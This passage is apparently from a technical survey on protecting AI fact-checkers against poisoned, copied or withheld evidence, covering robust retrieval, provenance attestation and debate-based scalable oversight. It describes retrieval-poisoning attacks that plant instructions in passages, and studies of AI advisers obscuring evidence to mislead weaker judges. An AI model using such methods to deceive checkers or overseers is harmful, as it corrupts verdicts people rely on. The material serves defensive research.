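A certificate shows that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be false. The three favourable drug trials give a vote of 3 to 0, which one forged report couldn't overturn, even though the caller has withheld seven other trials. Reading documents separately also fails when a claim depends on several of them. For example, none of the three passages about Acme's founder establishes on its own that the founder was born in France. Reading passages in larger groups would let the model combine them, but it leaves fewer votes, so a few false passages can control a larger share.

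### Removing documents that contradict the majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A second model tests every pair of answers for contradiction. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher.

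The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, where the attack is an instruction embedded in one passage. The question scores are percentages correct, and the biography scores are out of 100:

| Task and attack | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Questions, first passage false | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Questions, tenth passage false | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
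| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, first passage false | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, tenth passage false | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of the loss in quality because the model writes its final answer from whole documents instead of keywords.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) form many small combinations of the retrieved texts and represent each as a point, with similar combinations close together. They find the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points and build the model's input from the combination at the centre. They prove a limit on how far false texts can move that centre. With 20% of the texts poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on one benchmark, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

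The proof holds only if more than half of the combinations contain no false texts. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two texts are false, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough, but if three are false, only 21 are. The limit also applies to a distance between representations of text, so unlike the voting certificate, it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

All three methods favour the majority, which is a problem when the minority is right. If several sources report that American emissions fell and one reports the rise in 2018, ReliabilityRAG may discard the one source that conflicts with the others. The methods could also discard an honest correction to a widely repeated error.

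### How many documents might be false

The guarantees hold only if the number of false documents stays within a limit, and the checker can't directly measure that number. The main proof for ReliabilityRAG assumes that at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are false. With a perfect contradiction test, the guarantee would hold for any share below half. As Xiang and colleagues expected, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten passages were false. They argue that even people couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones.

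Shen and colleagues argue that the limit is realistic for web search, because an attacker first has to reach the top results, and search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades. Tan and colleagues consider poisoning a large share of a database prohibitively expensive.

But an attacker needs to supply a large share of the packet, not of the database. Even Fact2Fiction's smallest attack supplied most of the evidence that one fact-checker retrieved, which would have defeated any majority vote. The limit is more plausible for well-covered subjects than for obscure ones, where a few posts can dominate the results.

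### Copies of one story

A vote also assumes that each document reflects a separate source. If a drug has a 50% chance of working and each independent positive trial multiplies the odds by 3.5, three such trials multiply the odds by about 43 and raise the probability to 98%. Three copies of one trial report raise it only to 78%, because they are evidence from only one trial.

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Most of the copies were stories from news agencies, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated material.

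If four of the seven supporting documents in the earlier example reprint one agency story, whoever plants that story controls four votes, but the certificate allowed for only two false documents. Counting the four as one source leaves a vote of 4 to 2, and replacing a single document can then tie the vote.

Metales and colleagues tested whether LLM judges make this correction themselves. The claims were false statements about invented people, so the judges had little to go on except the reports. The table shows how often they accepted the claims:

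| Judge | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation and largely ignored the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the label by rejecting every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted most claims when given a single report.

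The researchers' remedy is to group the copies and show the judge only the earliest report from each group. Matching text found 92% of lightly edited reprints but missed all 600 articles that language models had reworded. To catch those, the researchers treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and figures were absent from the earlier one. This caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

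They then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. With one report per group, phi4 accepted 9% of false claims for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details, down from between 57% and 67%. It also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

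Counting groups without a judge worked badly. If a rule accepts any claim that appears in two groups, an attacker who publishes ten copies succeeds if the detector misses at least one, which happens 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Publishing more copies would raise that chance.

Journalists' rewrites are harder to trace than machine rewrites. When reporters rewrite an agency story or a press release, they usually add names and figures of their own, and the test recognised only 17% of such articles. It also can't detect when two outlets agree on a false story and write it separately, a problem Metales and colleagues leave open.

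Discarding a second report from the same source can lose information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) therefore compares the results of deduplication and other remedies against exact probabilities, at several levels of dependence between reports.

Checkers may not be independent of one another either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that counts a second source as confirmation only if it shares no narrator, model family or earlier source with the first. The system withheld confirmation in all eight tests where it should have. But it needs a record of where each report came from, which a checker reading web pages often lacks.

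### Weighting sources by credibility

A checker can give more weight to credible sources instead of weighting every document equally. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed score for its type of source. Peer-reviewed articles get 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A peer-reviewed article with a relevance of 0.5 narrowly outranks a blog post with a relevance of 0.9 (0.475 against 0.45).

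The scores are assumptions about health information, not measurements, and they can favour the wrong document. Before its retraction, the *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania preprints would have received the top score.

Shen and colleagues measured the trade-off using search rank as the sign of credibility. A second version of ReliabilityRAG samples from 50 documents and gives each one 90% of the weight of the document above it, so each draw is about 175 times as likely to pick the first document as the last. With GPT-4o-mini, it answered 68.6% of general questions correctly without an attack. Attacking the last document did not change accuracy, but attacking the first reduced it to 60.8%. Weighting by rank therefore helps against false documents that rank low but gives more influence to those that rank high.

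Language models favor some sources over others even without instructions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse these preferences. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. An operator who relies on a model to weigh credibility should therefore remove copies before the model compares the sources.

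### Searching for the other side

A checker that runs its own search can still collect one-sided evidence if its search terms favour one answer. Some checkers first have a model write an imaginary fact-check, then look for real documents that resemble it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tests whether the evidence and the verdict change depending on whether the imaginary fact-check supports the claim, refutes it or covers both sides.

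Other systems deliberately look for opposing evidence. *FALCA* (2026) adds a "falsifier" agent that is told to look for evidence against a proposed answer before evidence for it. If the proposed answer is that something doesn't exist, the agent has to search hard for a counterexample, and failing to find one isn't enough for the answer to pass. This is close to Menick and colleagues' suggestion for negative claims. *OpenFC* (2026) requires its fact-checking agent to retrieve outside evidence before it gives a verdict, and allows a verdict of "conflicting evidence" when credible sources disagree.

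Pavlíček and colleagues found that more searching doesn't always raise accuracy. But their system looked for missing evidence in general, and nobody had slanted the packets. Searching for opposing evidence can help more when the caller has removed that evidence.

Suppose the seven unfavourable drug trials are public, and the checker's search finds each one with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. It will find at least one 99% of the time. Half the time it will find four or more, enough to bring the probability that the drug works below 50%, even if the checker assumes there are no further trials. If the search finds each report with a probability of 80%, it will find at least four 97% of the time. But if the company never published the seven reports, the search will find none of them, and the checker will have only the three favourable reports the caller sent.

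## Attestation: what can be proved about a document

A search can't find a report that nobody published, but someone other than the company may know that the trial took place and be able to prove it. An *attestation* is a checkable, usually signed, statement about a document's origin and history. A checker might want attestations of five different properties:

1. Nobody has altered the document.
2. It came from the stated source.
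3. It existed at the stated time.
4. It is the current version.
5. The caller withheld nothing relevant.

A caller could prove the first four for each of the three favourable drug reports and still hide the other seven.

### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A checker that has the hash of a trial report can therefore detect any alteration by hashing the copy it was given and comparing the two hashes. It has to get the original hash from someone other than the caller, who could otherwise alter the report and send a new hash to match.

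A digital signature also identifies the source. The hospital signs the report's hash with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is much stronger evidence of the source than the "author" attribute in Google's grounding service, which the caller fills in. Relying on the signature still means trusting that the public key belongs to the hospital and that nobody has stolen the private key.

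Organisations called certification authorities vouch for which key belongs to which website, and they sometimes vouch for the wrong one. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs make a wrong certificate much easier to discover, though they don't prevent it from being issued.

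The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for *content credentials*, which are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph or video, describing how it made or changed the file. Each record includes a hash of the file. A reader has to trust the companies whose devices and programs sign these records. A missing record proves little, because many genuine files never had one and some websites remove them. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene, so a picture with a valid record can still mislead.

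### Notarised web sessions

Few web pages carry a signature that a third party can check. On an encrypted connection, the browser and the website share secret keys that protect the text from outsiders. Because the user's computer holds these keys too, the user could make up a page and produce a convincing recording of the session, just as they could fake a saved copy or a screenshot.

TLSNotary addresses this by adding a third party, the notary, to the connection. The user's computer and the notary each hold part of the secret keys, so the user can't fabricate the website's replies alone. The notary doesn't see the page, but it signs a commitment to the session, and the user can later reveal all or part of the text. DECO, a research protocol, is similar, except that the party who wants the proof holds the other part of the keys. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement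 is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a user could prove that a bank balance exceeds a certain sum without disclosing the balance. Neither system needs the website's cooperation.

With such a proof, a checker would no longer have to take the caller's word that a report appeared on the hospital's website. If a notary signed the session, the checker would still have to trust that the notary and the caller weren't colluding. The proof identifies the website but not the author, so a caller could post a comment on a respected site and then notarise the page. Because users can hide parts of a page, a caller could also reveal the paragraph about a drug's benefits and black out the one about its side effects, though the reader would see that something was missing.

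### Time and freshness

A service timestamps a document by signing the document's hash together with the date. The service doesn't need to see the document, but readers have to trust its clock and its honesty. The timestamp shows that the document existed by that date, though it could be much older.

A timestamp could show that a company wrote its rule for selecting trials before the results came in. But the company could timestamp ten rules, wait for the results, and reveal only the rule that picks the favourable trials. To exclude this possibility, a reader has to know how many rules the company timestamped.

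A genuine document can also be out of date. A copy of the *Cureus* article on bixonimania saved before its retraction still has the right text, publisher and date. To learn of the retraction, a checker has to ask the journal or someone who tracks retractions, and the answer has to be recent.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a general framework for such exchanges. It concerns the state of machines, but the roles and the timing problems carry over to documents. Suppose a search service wants to show that it is running an unmodified search program. Three parties take part:

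- The *attester* is the search server, which produces a signed report on its own software.
- The *verifier* compares that report with known-good values and issues a result.
- The *relying party* is the checker, which uses the result to decide whether to accept the server's search results.

In the "passport" model, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to any number of checkers. In the "background-check" model, the checker receives the server's report and forwards it to the verifier. Either way, the checker has to trust the verifier, and the verifier usually has to trust the manufacturer of the server's hardware.

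A passport can go out of date, so Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that one is recent. The signer can include a timestamp, which requires a trustworthy clock. The party that wants the proof can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and require the signature to cover it, which shows that the signature is newer than the request. A central service can also send everyone a new marker at regular intervals, and the signer includes the latest one.

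All three date the signature rather than the content. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older than the signature, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring they are still fresh. A hospital's server could sign a report today, with a nonce the checker sent a second ago, even if the hospital withdrew the report last year. To show that a report is current, the hospital has to state that it is the latest version.

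### A hash tree with eight documents

A hash tree lets one signature cover a whole collection. Suppose a registry holds eight trial reports on drugs A, B and C, sorted by drug and then by number:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | C1 | C2 |

The registry hashes each report, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. That last hash is the *root*, and the registry signs it. Here h3 is the hash of the third report, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on. To prove that B1 is in the registry, a caller sends the report and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The checker then computes

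h3 = H(B1)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, B1 is in the collection and nobody has altered it. The number of hashes grows slowly, because each step covers twice as many reports as the one before. A registry with a million reports would need only 20. (In Certificate Transparency, the hash function also receives a different prefix for documents than for pairs, so nobody can pass off a joined pair of hashes as a document.)

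An inclusion proof reveals nothing about the contents of the other seven reports. To prove that a report is absent, the caller has to use the sort order. Report B5 would come between B4 and C1, so the caller proves that those two are adjacent, which takes both records and the hashes h5, h8 and h1234. If the tree weren't sorted, B5 could be anywhere, and the checker would have to look at all eight reports.

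Certificate Transparency logs list entries in the order they arrive, so they don't allow this short proof of absence. They do allow a proof that no old entry has been removed or changed. If the log once held only the first four reports, its root was h1234. The single hash h5678 then proves that those four reports are still at the start of the longer log, so anyone who kept the earlier root could detect a deletion. However, Laurie and colleagues note that a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so users still have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

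### Proving that nothing is missing

*Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*, by Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues, shows how to prove that an answer to a database query contains every matching record. The database's owner signs the root, and a separate publisher, whom nobody has to trust, answers queries. An answer is *inclusive* if everything in it belongs there, and *complete* if it contains everything that belongs. The caller's packet of three favourable reports is inclusive but incomplete.

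Suppose a checker asks for all reports on drug B. The publisher sends B1 to B4, together with the neighbours A2 and C1 and the hashes h1 and h8. The neighbours show where the range begins and ends. The method hashes each field of a record separately, so the publisher can reveal that the neighbours concern drugs A and C without disclosing their results. The checker can now compute the root. If the publisher leaves out B3, the checker can't reproduce the signed root from what remains, so it rejects the answer.

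*Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues) describes a scheme with the same goal that also respects rules about who may see which records.

Of the five properties, only proof of completeness directly addresses selective evidence. A report can have a valid hash, signature or date whether the caller sent it or hid it. A range proof compares the packet with the collection, so it can show that a report is missing.

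The proof still depends on the query. A query for "all reports on drug B with a positive result" would return a complete answer containing only favourable reports, so the checker or the user, not the caller, has to choose the query. The owner also has to file the records correctly. If the registry lists B3 under drug Z, by mistake or on purpose, the proof for drug B will still succeed. If a company never submitted a trial to the registry, no proof about the registry can reveal it.

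### Proving that a search ran correctly

Range proofs need a field to sort by, such as the drug's name. Retrieval for language models usually searches by meaning instead. A model converts each passage and each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The client normally sees only the results. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider could leave out items unfavourable to a sponsor or answer from an out-of-date copy of the collection.

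With V3DB, the provider publishes a hash-based commitment to each version of its collection. The provider answers queries immediately, and if a client challenges an answer, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed search procedure, run on that version, gives exactly the list the client received. The collection stays private, which suits paywalled archives and internal company documents. Producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for an index with 8,192 slots and 24 seconds for one with 65,536 slots and more demanding settings. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second.

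*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a more accurate type of search, which follows links between similar items. It proved a search of one million items in 0.8 seconds and a search of 100 million in 2.0 seconds, and a client could check either proof in under 0.1 seconds. In the paper's comparison, V3DB found the closest item at most half the time and needed 29.2 seconds to reach that accuracy, while Atlas exceeded it in 0.64 seconds.

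Text embeddings can be much longer than the ones in those tests, which makes proving slower. In a complete question-answering system, the most accurate version of Atlas needed 13.3 seconds of proving per query. Shortening the embeddings cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points. At 13.3 seconds each, a fact-checker that runs ten searches per claim would need more than two minutes of proving. Proving only disputed or randomly chosen searches, as V3DB allows, seems more practical.

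A correctly executed search can still miss evidence. Avramov and colleagues chose settings that found the closest item in just over 90% of queries. The search also returns a fixed number of results, so if a client asks for the three closest reports and ten are relevant, the proof will be valid even though seven are missing.

A dishonest provider could also build a bad index and then search it correctly. If the search follows links between items, for example, the provider could store an unfavourable report but link no other item to it, so no search would reach it. Atlas leaves the quality of the index to other techniques, and V3DB leaves the choice of the current version to signed bulletins or public logs.

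A provider could avoid zero-knowledge proofs by running the search in protected hardware and attesting to the software, as in RFC 9334. Qiu and colleagues object that this shifts trust to hardware makers and requires protected hardware for every query, even those nobody disputes.

Other systems attest different parts of the process. *TrustRAG* (2026) checks documents' proofs of provenance before ranking them, and returns a certificate that clients can use to repeat the checks. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proves which dataset a model was trained on. That could matter to a hospital that allows only approved training data, but the proof doesn't show which documents the model received with a particular question.

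### Signed outputs and tool results

A user who sees the verdict "supported" may want proof of which packet produced it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension that lets a language-model service sign the link between a request and its output. The proposal was partly motivated by an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. These services had appeared in 187 research papers, and nearly 46% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity.

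AEX works as follows:

1. The client sends a request and chooses which of its fields the signature must cover. It can add a nonce.
2. The service converts the covered part of the request to a standard form and hashes it, then does the same for the output.
3. The service signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to its response.
4. The client computes the hashes from its own copies and checks the signature.

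Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX then combines the hash Hᵢ of each piece with a running value:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

A missing, added or reordered piece changes the final value. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the request or the output, it adds a signed receipt that links the old hash to the new one.

If a checker used AEX, a caller who obtained "supported" for three of ten drug reports couldn't present the verdict as a judgement on all ten. But AEX signs each exchange separately, so a caller could submit the same packet repeatedly until they got the verdict they wanted, then show only the last exchange, with its valid signature.

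Guan states that a valid AEX signature doesn't prove that the output is true, that the service used a particular version of a model, or that there were no hidden prompts or private retrieval. A checker's operator could therefore add a hidden instruction to treat common knowledge as supported. AEX also doesn't help if the signer is dishonest. Verification took between about 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds in a prototype, but the prototype ran on a single machine with a simulated model, so the test doesn't show how AEX would perform in a commercial service.

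Similar methods can show whether an AI agent made the searches it reports. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt containing hashes of each call's input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call it didn't make. The receipt also records the number of results, which could reveal that a search returned ten reports when the agent shared only three.

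This design uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable for an operator checking its own agent, but not for an outsider who distrusts the operator. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures instead and stores the receipts in a hash tree. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the recipient of an agent's action attests the receipt.

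Deployment is limited so far. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four vendors offer signed tool calls or a similar feature. Anthropic, for example, signs its models' reasoning so that its own service can recognise the text when a user sends it back. *Beyond Training* classes this kind of signing as a provider guarantee, not provenance that a third party can verify.

### Which property exposes which deception

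Each deception in the drug example calls for a different proof:

- If the caller alters a negative report or inserts an order to the checker, the report's hash no longer matches the hospital's.
- If the caller invents an eleventh report under the hospital's name, it lacks the hospital's signature.
- If the company chooses its selection rule after seeing the results, it has no timestamp from before them.
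- If the hospital has corrected a report since the caller saved it, the hospital's latest signed list will show a newer version.
- If the caller withholds seven reports, a complete list of the trials will show that they exist.

A signature can also show who wrote comments that argue for a verdict without adding facts, so the Provenance Gate can keep them out of the trusted record.

The table shows how far each property protects against four kinds of bad evidence:

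| Property | Selective | Forged | Outdated | Genuine but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No | Exposes altered text | No | No |
| From the stated source | No | Exposes a false author | No | No |
| Existed at the stated time | Only exposes a rule written too late | Exposes backdating | No | No |
| Current version | No | No | Yes | Only if the source has corrected it |
| Nothing withheld | Yes, within a defined collection | No | Only if the collection includes newer versions | No |

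The last column is nearly empty because attestation concerns a document's history, not its accuracy. Even with all five attestations, the Texas oil company's website would still have been untrue.

### What trial registration adds

Registering a trial puts it on a public list before the results are known. The entry normally states the planned number of patients and the main outcome the researchers will measure. If the registry lists ten trials of the drug and the caller sends three reports, the checker can detect that seven are missing, even if nobody published them. It can then count the missing reports as evidence against the drug, which lowers the probability that the drug works to 4%.

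Registration works best if readers ignore unregistered trials. A company running ten trials can't know in advance which will succeed, so it has to register all ten if it wants to be able to use any favourable result. If it registered only three and ran the other seven in secret, it couldn't use a favourable result from those seven. It would have chosen the three without knowing their results, so they would be strong evidence if they all came out positive.

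Certificate Transparency relies on a similar incentive. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to submit them. Leading medical journals have required trial registration as a condition of publication since 2005. A checker could likewise give no weight to a trial report unless a registry listed the trial before it began.

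Registration also exposes a subtler kind of selection, in which a company changes a trial's main outcome. Suppose the company registered a trial to test whether the drug prevents heart attacks, then published a report that it lowers blood pressure. The report may be accurate, but a checker can detect the change by comparing it with the registry.

However, a report may be missing because the trial is still running. If that is true of two of the seven unreported trials, only eight have finished, and the probability that the drug works is 24% rather than 4%. The registry therefore has to record which trials have finished, but sponsors don't always update their entries or post results on time. A checker also has to find every relevant entry, which may mean searching several registries under every name the drug has had during its development.

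For most claims, no such list exists. Nobody registers the evidence on whether a company has 850 employees or a town has the most roundabouts before looking for it. A checker can ask for every document in a particular archive but can't prove that the archive contains everything relevant to the claim.

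## Oversight of AI systems by judges who see only quoted or retrieved material

Somebody who has read the same archive as the caller can point out what the caller left out, though nobody can prove that the archive holds everything relevant to a claim. AI safety researchers have studied this kind of check as part of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising an AI system that knows or can do more than its supervisor. The supervisor, or judge, may be a person or a weaker model. Often the judge can't read all the evidence and has to rely on what the stronger system selects.

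In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### A story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate by hiding a text from the judge. Two people read a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge started with only the question and the two answers. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. Judges could rarely guess the answer before the debate, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

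Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. A round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, under this scoring rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

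Without the penalty, a patient judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The penalty means that a judge who is 99.5% sure should stop even if the next round would certainly reveal the answer, because removing the remaining doubt would add only about 0.045 points to the judge's score on average, less than the penalty for another round.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The adviser could present twice as much argument and quotation per round as a single debater, so the judge could see as much as in a debate.

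### What a verified quotation proves

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only the verified quotations.

Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the program's copy of the text. The debater may still misrepresent what they mean or leave out a sentence that qualifies them. GopherCite's quotation about Red Bull, for example, was verbatim. In the airline transcript from *MiniCheck*, a debater could quote Trippler's "those are in their control" without the exception for weather that follows, and the program would still verify it.

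Verification also does not show that the text is true. The experiments avoid this problem by using fiction, where the right answer is whatever a careful reader takes from the story. They can test whether a judge learns what a hidden text supports, but not whether debate would expose a text that is wrong.

### Two debaters or one adviser

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% of the time with one human adviser. The debates were 68% as long as the sessions with one adviser and used 61% as much quoted evidence.

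The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the wrong verdicts under consultancy, while the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage in 46% of the wrong verdicts under debate. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled advisers to obscure more evidence and more skilled debaters to miss less. However, they found no difference between the two formats when they used GPT-4 as the debater and adviser.

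Khan and colleagues did find a difference with models, using GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect that people would do better than that on the questions in their own study. For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and reading the story, while the adviser closed about 13%.

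The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model, which hadn't seen the story, rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised it. No one rebuts an adviser defending a wrong answer, so better arguments mislead more judges. In a debate, the opponent also becomes more persuasive and can quote the passage that contradicts the false claim.

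The same would happen with the ten drug trials. If one debater quotes the three favourable reports, an opponent who has read all ten can quote the unfavourable ones, which a single adviser has no reason to mention.

### When the judge can read the passage

A debater who points out omitted text is less useful to a judge who could have found it alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and with unaided judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the researchers assigned the sides. In the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat an unaided judge, but not a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debate gave little or no advantage over an unaided judge.

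The researchers warn that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also ran a version in which the adviser chose its own answer. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. They also ran debates in which one side defended its own choice and the other opposed it. Compared with this consultancy, judges did slightly worse when that choice was right and much better when it was wrong. The improvement on wrong choices matters a good deal if verdicts serve as training rewards, because it makes training less likely to reinforce the stronger model's mistakes.

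All these models are several generations old. Two studies from 2026 used newer ones, and neither hid a text from the judge.

### May 2026: a critic for code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. Neither model was assigned a position to defend. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

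The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
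| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be chance. The first gain also depended partly on wording, and fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected stayed roughly level. A critic can give the judge something concrete to work through, such as an input on which the program fails.

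Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to test the critic's objection instead of just reporting that the critic disagreed. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't improve. The critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's response.

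The study covers only five pairings, and the two conditions failed together, so it can't show which one matters more. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the result. The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the method takes less work than a full debate.

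### October 2026: people and models judge claims about science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and a range of models. The 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one assigned to argue for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words.

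The researchers recorded each judge's prior beliefs and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept the false claim that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

The table compares accuracy before and after. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the format had no effect:

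| Judges and format | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, though their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A p-value of 1.0 gives no support for Carro and colleagues' further claim that the benefit carried over to related questions.

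The model figures in the table come from judges that the researchers hadn't given a starting belief. In most settings, debate didn't help model judges to a degree comparable to human judges, and adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

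### Why the two studies disagree

Elasky and colleagues found large gains for model judges in three of five pairings, while Carro and colleagues found few. Only the October study used human judges, so the disagreement concerns only model judges. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. A model judge can check a critic's counterexample by tracing the program on it, but when two debaters disagree about aviation policy in the 1970s, a judge with no documents can only compare their arguments with its own memory.

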